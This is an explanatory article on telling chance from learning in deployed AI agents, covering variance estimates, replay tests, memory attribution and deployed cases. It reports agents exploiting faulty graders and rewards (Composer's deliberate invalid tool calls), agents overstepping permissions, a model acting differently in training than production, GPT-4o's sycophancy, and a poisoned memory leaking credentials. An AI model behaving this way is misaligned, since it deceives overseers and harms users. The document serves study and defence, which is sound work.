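Zeng and colleagues separated rerun variance from history variance by freezing each agent after it had learned and then testing it repeatedly. They covered seven learning methods, six models and four benchmarks: simulated household chores (ALFWorld), spreadsheet editing (SpreadsheetBench), questions about US Treasury documents (OfficeQA) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench). For each combination they ran, they produced 8 or 16 learning histories and tested each resulting agent 8 or 16 times on tasks it had not learned from. In total, they ran 1,030 learning histories and over 2.1 million test trajectories.

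Suppose there are $R$ agents from separate learning histories, and each takes the test $M$ times. Let $s_r^2$ be the sample variance of agent $r$'s scores. The estimate of rerun variance is the average of these:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} s_r^2$$

The variance of the agents' average scores is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/M$, so the estimate of history variance subtracts the rerun term:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(\bar X_r - \bar X\right)^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{M}$$

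Here $\bar X_r$ is agent $r$'s average score and $\bar X$ is the average over all agents. Suppose eight refund agents each take a test eight times. If a single agent's scores have a variance of 16, and the eight averages have a variance of 6, then $\hat\tau^2$ is 6 − 16/8 = 4. The rerun standard deviation σ is 4 points, and the history standard deviation τ is 2 points. Occasionally the subtraction gives a negative number, which means the agents differ no more than they would from noise alone. Zeng and colleagues set τ to zero when this happened, in 9 of 117 cases.

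Across all the combinations, σ ranged from about 1 to 4.5 points and was largest on Terminal-Bench, while τ ranged from 0 to 12.3 points.

| Method, model and benchmark | Success before learning | Average success after | σ (points) | τ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench | 72.4% | 71.9% | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| SkillOpt-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna, SpreadsheetBench | 69.4% | 74.0% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
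| GEPA, GPT-5.4 nano, ALFWorld | 48.4% | 60.6% | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| AHE, GPT-5.4 nano, SpreadsheetBench | 58.4% | 54.8% | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Meta-Harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ALFWorld | 66.8% | 97.1% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

SkillOpt-Lite edits a skill file, GEPA rewrites the agent's instructions, and AHE and Meta-Harness rewrite the software around the model. On ALFWorld, GEPA raised success by 12 points on average, but with a τ of 7.4, one company might gain 5 points and another 20, so a single learning history can mislead.

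ReasoningBank had a small τ in Zeng and colleagues' tests, between 0 and 3.9 points, although it had increased the spread in Ye and colleagues' runs in the default order. Zeng and colleagues froze its memory after 18 to 100 tasks, while Ye and colleagues let it accumulate lessons over hundreds of tasks, which gave their runs more time to diverge. Its average effect in Zeng and colleagues' tests was also usually small, which left little room for the resulting agents to differ.

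### How many learning histories a comparison needs

In the 171 published results, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ points between two methods, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need about

$$N = 2\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2 \left(\tau^2 + \sigma^2\right)$$

learning histories for each method, if they test each resulting agent once. On Terminal-Bench, the combined standard deviation $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ is typically 4.1 points. A difference of 3.4 points then takes 2 × (2.8/3.4)² × 4.1² = 22.8, or 23 learning histories per method. One learning history on this benchmark uses about 43 million tokens, so 23 of them would use about a billion before any testing.

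On Terminal-Bench, testing each agent many times would reduce the number to about 3, because most of the noise is variation between reruns of the same agent. On ALFWorld, repeated testing would reduce it only from 19 to 9, because more of the variation comes from the learning histories.

Researchers who compare methods using one learning history and one test per method often misidentify the best one. Zeng and colleagues simulated such comparisons among the four methods that change only text. A single comparison identified the best method 73% of the time on ALFWorld but only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for random guessing.

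### Why copies drift apart

Zeng and colleagues used 100 skills and 11 command-line tasks to test how well methods that keep higher-scoring changes can recognise a good change. They gave the selection rule one attempt with each skill on each task, and used at least seven other attempts to measure how good the skill really was. Given two skills, the rule picked the better one 49.7% of the time. The rules built into SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, which use two attempts, picked the better skill 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the full trajectory without being told the outcome did so 45% to 49% of the time.

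One attempt with each skill reveals little about which is better. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time with one skill and 50% with another. The better skill succeeds while the other fails in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of comparisons, and the reverse happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The remaining half are ties. If a coin toss decides the ties, this comparison picks the better skill 55% of the time.

The methods usually compare scores over several tasks, which makes the better skill easier to identify than in this test. Zeng and colleagues used 18 tasks for validation on Terminal-Bench. With that many tasks, the rule would pick the better of those two skills about 73% of the time, or about 57% if the true difference were only 3 points.

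Some skills were useful. Zeng and colleagues tried another 100 skills 16 times on each of 10 new tasks. Picking the best skill for each task gave a success rate 3.4 points higher than luck alone would have produced if all the skills were equally good. A selection rule that uses only 18 results will usually fail to detect an improvement that small.

Copies also diverge when changes are kept almost at random. In the re-evaluation of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA on Terminal-Bench, where the recorded gains had vanished, $\tau^2$ rose from zero to between 4.2 and 24.5 squared points by the final round, depending on the method and model, or a τ of about 2 to 5 points.

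That growth occurred on the 18 tasks that the agents used to select changes. On the 53 separate test tasks, most estimates of τ for Terminal-Bench were close to zero, although the estimate for GEPA with GPT-5.6 Luna was 6.0 points. Copies can therefore differ noticeably on a small set of familiar tasks even when their average scores on a broader set are similar.

### Gains that were larger than the noise

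In other experiments, learning gave similar results each time. In *ERSkill*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught agents skills for searching their records of long conversations. Each skill is a sequence of search steps, such as finding a person's name and then looking for related events, and a small trained program picks a skill for each question. They ran the whole learning process five times with each of two models and scored the results on three benchmarks. The share of answers that a language model judged correct had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points across runs.

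Spreads this small are not unusual. The typical standard deviation of a single run in Zeng and colleagues' experiments was 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark, but the gain was larger. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about conversations over many sessions, agents with GPT-5.4 nano answered an average of 70.4% correctly over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. A version that kept its three original search skills answered 61.8% correctly. The difference of 8.6 points is more than four standard deviations, although the version with fixed skills appears to have had only one run.

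Chen and colleagues took their main results from one of the five runs. In all six combinations of model and benchmark, that run's accuracy was 0.8 to 3.0 points above the five-run average. Readers who saw only the main results would slightly overestimate how well the method works.

In *SkillGLoW*, Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026) found larger gains. Their system groups tasks with similar solutions, writes one general skill for each group, and keeps a new set of skills only if the agent does about as well or better with it in real attempts. Across three models and four benchmarks, success rose in all 12 combinations, by 17.2 points on average. If every task in a run had the same chance of success, luck alone would give that average a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

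The size of the gain is less certain. Each figure comes from the best round of a single learning history and was measured on the same tasks that the agent learned from, so the winner's curse probably inflates it. On 60 new household tasks, the three models' average success rate rose from 73.9% to 83.9%. One model attempted 30 new software problems three times each, and its success rate rose from 40.0% (36 of 90 attempts) to 45.6% (41 of 90), a difference that could easily be luck. Yan and colleagues also could not estimate τ, because they had only one learning history per combination.

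### What makes learning repeatable

The experiments differ in their tasks, their feedback and the number of repeats, so a comparison between them can only suggest an explanation.

| Experiment | Learning histories | Results used to judge a change | Average change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, ReasoningBank, WebArena in default order | 3 | None (the agent kept every lesson) | +1.5 points |
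| Zeng and colleagues, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, Terminal-Bench validation tasks | 8 | One attempt at each of up to 18 tasks | −3.2 to +0.4 |
| Zeng and colleagues, Meta-Harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ALFWorld | 8 | One attempt at each of 100 tasks | +30.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano, LoCoMo | 5 | One answer to each of 152 questions | +8.6 |
| Yan and colleagues, 12 combinations | 1 each | Attempts at 20 to 53 tasks | +17.2 |

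Repeating the learning process more times reveals instability but does not reduce it. Better feedback can make learning more reliable. Luck gives each score a standard deviation of up to 12 points with 18 tasks and a 60% success rate, compared with about 4 points with 152 questions and a 70% success rate. Chen and colleagues' agents also had known correct answers to learn from, so they were less likely to reject a good change or keep a bad one.

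The size of the available improvement probably matters even more. Meta-Harness gained 30 points on ALFWorld with a τ of only 1.3 because the original agent was shown only the last two steps of its own work. Changing only this setting gained 29 points in one run. An improvement that large shows up even in a noisy test, so every learning history is likely to include it.

The clearest evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who changed the size of the improvement while keeping the task the same. SpreadsheetBench's released grader read every formula as an empty cell, so an agent could gain about 30 points by writing plain numbers instead. The agent learned to do this in all eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite with GPT-5.4 nano. After the researchers repaired the grader, plain numbers still gained about 6 points, or only two or three of the 39 validation tasks, because the grader could not calculate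 some formulas. Only 2 of the 12 agents that learned with the repaired grader kept the habit.

This case also shows that repeatable learning isn't always good learning. All eight runs agreed because they exploited the same fault. Zeng and colleagues checked the largest gains they could find on 12 benchmarks, and where they could repair such a fault, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. One of the benchmarks was LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice mathematics test in which the answer that a stronger result is provable was correct whenever it appeared. Yan and colleagues also used that benchmark, but without it, their average gain over the other nine combinations is still 19.1 points.

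The tasks affect how much an agent can improve. Many household chores need the same search procedure, so one good lesson helps with most of them. Command-line tasks have less in common. The best method in Zeng and colleagues' main Terminal-Bench tests gained only 1.0 point with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 3.6 with GPT-5.6 Luna, although both models had plenty of room to improve.

### Retraining, real customers and slow servers

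All four experiments kept the model's weights fixed, and the agents learned through memory, skills, instructions or the surrounding software. The estimates of τ therefore may not apply to a company such as Cursor, which retrains its model on users' responses. Each update combines feedback from many users, which could average out individual accidents, but any mistake in the update reaches every user at once.

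All the tasks came from benchmarks, and the agents got clearer feedback than many deployed agents would. Ye and colleagues, for instance, told the agent whether it had passed each benchmark task, whereas a deployed refund agent may learn only that a customer stopped replying. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive. The repeated runs did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. These two models' results vary less between reruns on some tasks, which might make good changes easier to recognise.

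Zeng and colleagues count any variation in the test environment as part of σ, along with token sampling, and on the command line this variation can be large. When they allowed two hours for every attempt in their test of 100 skills, agents succeeded 49.2% of the time. Under Terminal-Bench's normal limits of 15 to 30 minutes, only 39.7% of the same attempts would have succeeded. On one task, which involved reconstructing a program that draws an image, the success rate would have fallen from 41.4% to 4.8%. When an attempt finishes close to the limit, a busy server can turn a success into a failure, which then looks like randomness in the agent.

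## Tests that trace a change in behaviour to chance or to learning

A customer asks an online shop when the replacement lid for her kettle will arrive. The shop's refund agent answers but also refunds the kettle, which she had not requested. The agent has been storing notes for two months, and the shop wants to know whether the refund came from an unlikely random draw during token sampling or from a lesson in those notes. Repeating the whole learning process many times would show what such agents usually learn, but not what went wrong in this one.

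Reading a transcript seldom shows whether chance or learning changed an agent's behaviour. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best automated judges find the step that caused the failure only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader of a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that was merely present. For example, a note about refunds may be in the context of every conversation, including the many that end properly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's history should run the same agent from the same saved state with a different history.

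### Restore, replay, rerun and swap

For the refund agent, the test has seven steps.

1. Define the odd behaviour before running anything, for example "the agent issues a refund that the customer did not request".
2. Restore the agent to its state just before the conversation began, with the same model version, instructions, memory, skills and tools. Connect it to a simulated refund tool so that no money moves.
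3. Check that the restored agent and its surroundings behave like the originals.
4. When the agent makes a tool call that it also made in the original run, return the recorded result.
5. Run the agent many times with new random draws and count the unrequested refunds.
6. Put back the memory from before the suspected change, keep everything else the same, and run the agent the same number of times.
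7. If the refund rates differ, replace individual notes with neutral ones of similar length to find out which notes matter.

The restart has to come before the notes first enter the context. In Shah's refund example, the agent decides to pay in one step and calls the refund tool in the next. If testers restart just before the call, the conversation already contains the decision, so the agent will probably pay with either memory. Testers would then wrongly conclude that the note didn't cause the payment.

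Replaying recorded results works only while the agent makes the same calls as before. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a fixed rule for calls with no recorded match. The shop could answer them from a copy of the order database as it stood that day, and reset the copy after each run. The model itself has to run live. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) compared replays that ran part of the system live with replays that took everything from the record, using six recorded failures with simulated model calls. They deliberately broke the safeguards in the agents' tools. The partly live replays caught every broken safeguard that let the recorded unsafe action through, while the fully recorded replays caught none.

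Step 3 is easy to skip because a faulty copy can look perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed script instead of a model to choose the actions. The restored files were identical to the originals, and five copies restored from the same state always behaved alike. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the snapshot had left out the current position of the random number generator. Once they saved it, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies with one another would have missed the fault. Comparing final results would also have missed it, because the script retried each failed call until it worked.

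*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports similar hidden differences in replays of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In four cases, the outputs and the grader's verdict matched but the stored data did not.

The swap also holds the outside world fixed. If the suspect note had already led the agent to alter this customer's order record, both groups of reruns would start from the altered record, and the test would miss that part of the note's effect. To measure it, testers have to start the reruns from a point before the record changed.

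### What the shop must have saved

| Record | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact text sent to the model at each call | The search step might retrieve different notes or policy pages today |
| The model version and sampling settings, both as requested and as sent | The software may have changed or dropped a setting |
| The model's full output and the action that the software parsed from it | Testers can see where a rerun first departs from the original |
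| Every tool call with its arguments, result and any error | Testers can return the same results |
| Retries, timeouts and decisions by safety filters | These can send the same model output down a different path |
| Dated copies of the memory, skills, instructions and weights | Testers need an earlier version to swap in |
| The state of every random number generator within reach | Without it, an exact replay can fail |

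Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging most of what happens during the conversation. *AgentRewind* (2026) keeps a compact log, with one line for each model or tool call and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its input. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) adds that the software should return a recorded result only after checking that the new request has the same content as the original and comes at the same point in the run. Otherwise the agent could receive a result recorded for a different request.

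Recording adds only 23 microseconds to each call in Chawla and Koul's system, compared with an assumed 300 milliseconds for the model to respond. The dated copies of the memory are probably the easiest item to forget. Many systems log conversations but keep only the current version of the memory, which would leave the shop with no earlier version to swap in.

### The refund test

Suppose the restored agent issues the unrequested refund in 19 of 100 reruns with its current memory and in 4 of 100 with its memory from two months ago. The original refund doesn't count among the 19, because it prompted the test.

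If the memory made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be 23 refunds in 200 runs, or 0.115. The difference between the two rates, divided by its standard error, is

$$z = \frac{0.19 - 0.04}{\sqrt{0.115 \times 0.885 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}\right)}} = \frac{0.15}{0.045} \approx 3.3$$

Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about once in 1,100 such tests. The change in memory therefore very probably raised the refund rate. The size of the increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 24 percentage points.

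Smaller tests would often miss the effect. With 20 reruns of each version, a typical result would be 4 refunds against 1, which gives a z of only 1.4. The shop needs about 70 reruns of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 19%, and about 550 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 8%.

The single refund that started the investigation is much weaker evidence. Suppose the shop knew that the refund rate was 4% if the agent had learned nothing relevant and 19% if it had learned to give such refunds. One refund is then 0.19/0.04 = 4.75 times as likely if the agent has learned to give them. Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. If the shop initially thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that the agent had learned this, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4.75:9, which is a probability of about 35%. If the shop initially put the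 chance at 1 in 100, the updated probability is below 5%.

Conversations without an unrequested refund also count as evidence. Each similar conversation that ends without one has a likelihood ratio of 0.81/0.96, or 0.84, so about nine of them offset the evidence from one refund. Even at a steady rate of 4%, a busy shop would see about 40 unrequested refunds in a thousand such conversations.

Even after the full test, the explanation for this customer's refund involves both chance and learning. With the current memory, the agent still does the right thing in 81 of 100 reruns and issues a refund in the other 19, so an unlucky draw was necessary. At most 4 of those 19 refunds would have happened with the old memory. If the measured rates are correct, the change in memory was therefore necessary for at least 15 of every 19 such refunds, or 79%.

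If the agent had issued the refund in about 4 of 100 reruns with each memory, the shop could treat it as a rare error that the agent had always been prone to. If the agent had never issued the refund in 100 reruns with each memory, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or the restored state could be missing whatever caused the refund.

### Removing one memory at a time

The swap shows that something in the new memory matters, but the two versions may differ by 40 notes. Testing each note separately with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm would flag about two harmless notes by chance. It is quicker to neutralise half the new notes, see whether the rate falls, and keep halving whichever group contains the cause. If a single note is responsible, this takes about six rounds.

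*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a harmful memory. Before each action, the system saves the agent's state and continues the run twice, with the same seed, tool state and environment. One continuation keeps all the retrieved memories. In the other, a language model has rewritten one of them to remove any suspicious instruction while keeping the harmless facts. The system records whether the rewrite changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, removed a policy violation or turned a failed task into a success. It repeats each pair three times and takes a majority vote on each of these outcomes.

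Reading an agent's memories isn't enough to identify which one caused its behaviour. In one example, an airline-booking agent retrieved five memories. One looked suspicious but was harmless, while another looked routine but contained an attacker's payment address. Only rewriting the routine-looking memory stopped the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

The replays are too slow to run while a customer waits, so the researchers used the replay results to train a small model that predicts which memories are harmful. This detector checks memories about 20 times as fast as direct replay. On a benchmark called AgentPoison, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it had an average precision (roughly the share of flagged memories that are harmful, averaged over stricter and looser settings) of 0.61. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples, scored 0.48, and random guessing scored 0.11. Training on three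 replays per memory instead of one raised the detector's score from 0.58 to 0.61, and further replays did not help.

Three replays can reveal a memory that nearly always changes what the agent does, but they will usually miss one that only changes the odds. Suppose the note in the refund example raises the rate from 4% to 19%, and the draws in the two continuations are effectively independent. A pair would show a refund with the note and none without it 0.19 × 0.96 = 18% of the time, and at least two of three pairs would do so only 9% of the time. The majority vote can also wrongly identify a harmless memory as the cause. If an agent broke a rule in half its runs whatever the memory contained, this would happen about 16% of the time. DriftGuard's benchmarks also use memories planted by attackers, which may have stronger effects than the lessons an agent writes for itself.

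Pan, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting one memory at a time can miss lessons that work together. For example, one note might record that customers with broken kitchenware give better ratings after a refund, while another tells the agent to settle everything in a single reply.

| Notes in memory | Unrequested refunds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4% |
| Ratings note only | 5% |
| Single-reply note only | 4% |
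| Both | 19% |

Removing the ratings note lowers the rate by 15 points, and removing the single-reply note lowers it by 14. Those effects add up to 29 points, although the two notes together raised the rate by only 15. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each note's effect over the possible orders of adding the notes. The ratings note adds 1 point if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its share is 8 points. The single-reply note adds 0 or 14, so its share is 7.

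Shah uses the same method to divide responsibility among the steps of a run. In a simulated case where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps responsibility scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero. The true total was 0.91. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for ten notes, so Shah tests only a random sample of orders.

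If two notes contain the same bad advice, removing either one alone may not change the agent's behaviour. A test that removes one note at a time would then wrongly indicate that neither contributed to it.

### Restoring one part of the agent

An agent may have changed its instructions as well as its memory, and restoring only one of them may not bring back the old behaviour. Tallam (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 mini in *Layered Mutability*. The agent's original self-description called for care and openness about uncertainty, while the edited version called for speed and decisiveness. While the edited version was in place, the agent could store messages from users who preferred speed to completeness. A second model then rated, from 1 to 7, how decisive the agent's answers were on five difficult workplace questions.

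| Self-description | No stored memory | With stored memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Edited | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The edit raised the score by 5 points. When the original description was restored but the memory was kept, the score was still 3.4 points above its starting value, which is 68% of the increase. An operator who checked only the instructions would have thought the agent was back to normal.

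The memory clearly affected the answers, but the experiment doesn't show that it preserved the effect of the edit. The users' messages asked directly for speed, so an agent with the original description might have stored them and become just as decisive. To test this, Tallam would have to let such an agent collect its own memory from the same messages.

Tallam's follow-up generated 240 answers with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using 50 unrelated technical questions and answers as the memory. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memory, the answers were still about 80% as far in meaning from the control answers as they had been with both the edited description and the memory. This is weak evidence that memory has a lasting effect. Tallam compared each control answer only with itself, which gives a distance of zero, and a second set of control answers would have shown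 how much of the distance was ordinary variation between runs. Adding any 50 items to the context might also have changed the answers. A planned study of 2,700 answers includes two new conditions, one with harmless filler text of the same length and one that restores the description and clears the memory. The second gives the model the same input as the control, so the filler is the more useful addition.

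### Counting how often the behaviour recurs

If a shop has no earlier copy of the memory, it can still rerun the current agent and see whether the odd behaviour returns. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used recurrence to argue that agents do not exceed their permissions merely by chance. They ran 13 models four times each on 648 tasks, all of which offer a tempting but unnecessary shortcut. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background.

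Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57.1% of runs. It overstepped at least once on 66% of tasks, and on those tasks it overstepped in 86% of runs on average. If every task had carried the same 57.1% risk, the model would have overstepped at least once on $1 - 0.429^4$ = 97% of tasks, and the average on those tasks would have been 59%. Particular tasks therefore lead this model to overstep repeatedly, and two Qwen models with similarly high rates show the same pattern.

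Cao and colleagues also point out that each model's overall rate had a standard deviation below 2 percentage points across the four runs. This is much weaker evidence against chance, because the standard deviation would also have been about 2 points if a coin toss had decided the outcome of each of the 648 tasks.

These agents carried nothing from one run to the next, so their overstepping was a stable habit that they had not learned during deployment. Recurrence is therefore not a sign of learning. A failure to recur does not rule learning out either, because an agent that had learned to issue unrequested refunds in 19% of runs would issue none in four reruns 43% of the time.

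### Seeds and weight updates

Testers can give both versions of the memory the same seeds so that luck affects them equally, which could reduce the number of reruns needed. This works only until the two runs produce different tokens, which usually happened early in Bjarnason and colleagues' runs. Shah does not solve the problem of matching draws across diverging runs. It is safer to plan the number of reruns as if all the draws were independent.

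On hosted models, the same seed may not reproduce even a single call. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model at temperature 1, and none of the four comparisons produced matching text. On servers they controlled, all 34 calls matched. When they regenerated whole conversations on the hosted model, 52 of 56 calls had already diverged from the original run. The refund test can still work in such cases because it compares rates rather than exact texts.

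Changes to a model's weights are harder to trace, and Tallam ranks them as the hardest kind to inspect and undo. A company that keeps old weights can swap them in to test whether an update as a whole changed the agent's behaviour. But nobody can delete one user's contribution from an update to a model such as Cursor's Composer. To test the effect of that contribution, the company would have to retrain the model without it. Retraining has its own random variation, so one retrained model would not be enough to show whether the contribution caused the change.

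### Detecting an unannounced model change

A hosted model may also have changed since the incident. In 2025, Anthropic had infrastructure faults that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The shop can alternate reruns with the old and new memory, so that any change in the model affects both equally. But the reruns would only show how the notes affect the current model. If both memories gave a refund rate of 4%, the notes might still have caused the original refund by influencing the earlier model.

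An outsider can check whether the model has changed by comparing samples of its output from two dates. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated this as a statistical test of whether both samples come from the same distribution. With ordinary prompts, this comparison takes many samples. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced a cheaper method that uses only the first token of each answer.

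The method relies on prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and an update raises one score by 0.02. At temperature 1, the probabilities move from 50% each to 50.5% and 49.5%, which is almost impossible to notice. At temperature 0.005, the score difference divided by the temperature is 4, so the favoured token appears 98% of the time.

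A shop would first send many random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that produced more than one first token. It would then sample each of these prompts repeatedly to record how often each token appears. Later it would repeat the sampling and test whether the proportions had changed. For most of the commercial services the researchers tried, finding suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method was about as accurate as the best existing methods that need the model's probabilities, and cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the text. But it needs a very low temperature, which a shop cannot set on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

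Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which makes the check even cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. Among the providers they list, each service had between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per year on average. Checking one service hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

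*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that output samples from the same model can differ considerably when companies run it with different software, so an alarm does not prove that the provider has replaced the model. A new model or new software could have caused the shop's unrequested refund, and both are outside the agent's memory. If the alarm dates the change to shortly before the refund, the shop should ask the provider what changed and, if the older version is still available, repeat the refund test on it.

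## Observations of deployed systems

Cursor has published some of the most detailed accounts of learning in a live product. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on the suggestions that users accept and reject.

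In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns an average of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best if it shows only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can then suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

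This kind of training needs the model to vary its suggestions randomly. Each update makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. A randomly sampled suggestion that a user accepts can therefore change the weights for every user, but its effect is very small. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next update. At a steady rate, that is 25 to 33 million requests per update. A programmer who makes 300 requests in that time supplies about 0.001% of the data.

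The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the missing suggestions were ones they would have rejected. The announcement gives no margin of error.

### Rewards that Composer exploited

Cursor then applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test comparing an improved Composer 1.5 with the old version. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent responded 10.3% faster.

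An A/B test is better evidence than a month-to-month comparison, because other changes to the product affect both groups of users. But Cursor doesn't report the number of users or the uncertainty, and the test covers only one learning history. The share of edits that last can also rise because an agent attempts fewer risky edits, as Composer did at one point when it learned to ask clarifying questions instead.

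Composer exploited a second fault in its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call. If a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success, then a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began to count those calls as failures.

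Both faults consistently rewarded the bad habit, so averaging over millions of interactions would have strengthened it. A second learning history with the same reward would probably have gone the same way, as all eight of Zeng and colleagues' spreadsheet runs did with the faulty grader. Cursor has described only one learning history, so nobody outside the company can check this.

Tests before release may also miss such habits. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, says, without giving figures, that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in training than in production. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. If it releases them, different customers' agents could come to differ in their weights as well as in their notes.

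### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case in which user feedback helped to make a deployed model worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

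The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched it. The A/B test measured whether users liked the answers, so it could miss sycophancy, as could the reward that had helped cause the problem.

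Random sampling cannot explain a shift this broad. The rollback reversed the whole update, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Measuring their contribution would have required training a version without them, and OpenAI describes no such test. It also gives no rate of sycophantic answers before or after the update.

Engineers gathered the ratings, trained a new version of GPT-4o and chose to release it, whereas Composer learns continuously. The GPT-4o update counts as learning during deployment only to the extent that ratings from live use changed the weights.

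Stored memories may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen them worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Liang and colleagues later found in the laboratory that memories from sessions in which users sought emotional support made models more sycophantic when judging mathematical work, arguments and poems.

### ChatGPT's changing answers in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found differences, some of them very large in GPT-4. The differences arose because OpenAI had replaced one version with another, not because of chance or learning by the deployed system.

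| GPT-4 test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies numbers as prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writes correct code, once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answers opinion questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers research questions as part of a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The first version of the study had reported an even larger fall on the number test, from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in that test were prime. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the fall reflected a change in the model's usual guess. When the critics tested 500 composite numbers without small factors, all the versions did equally badly.

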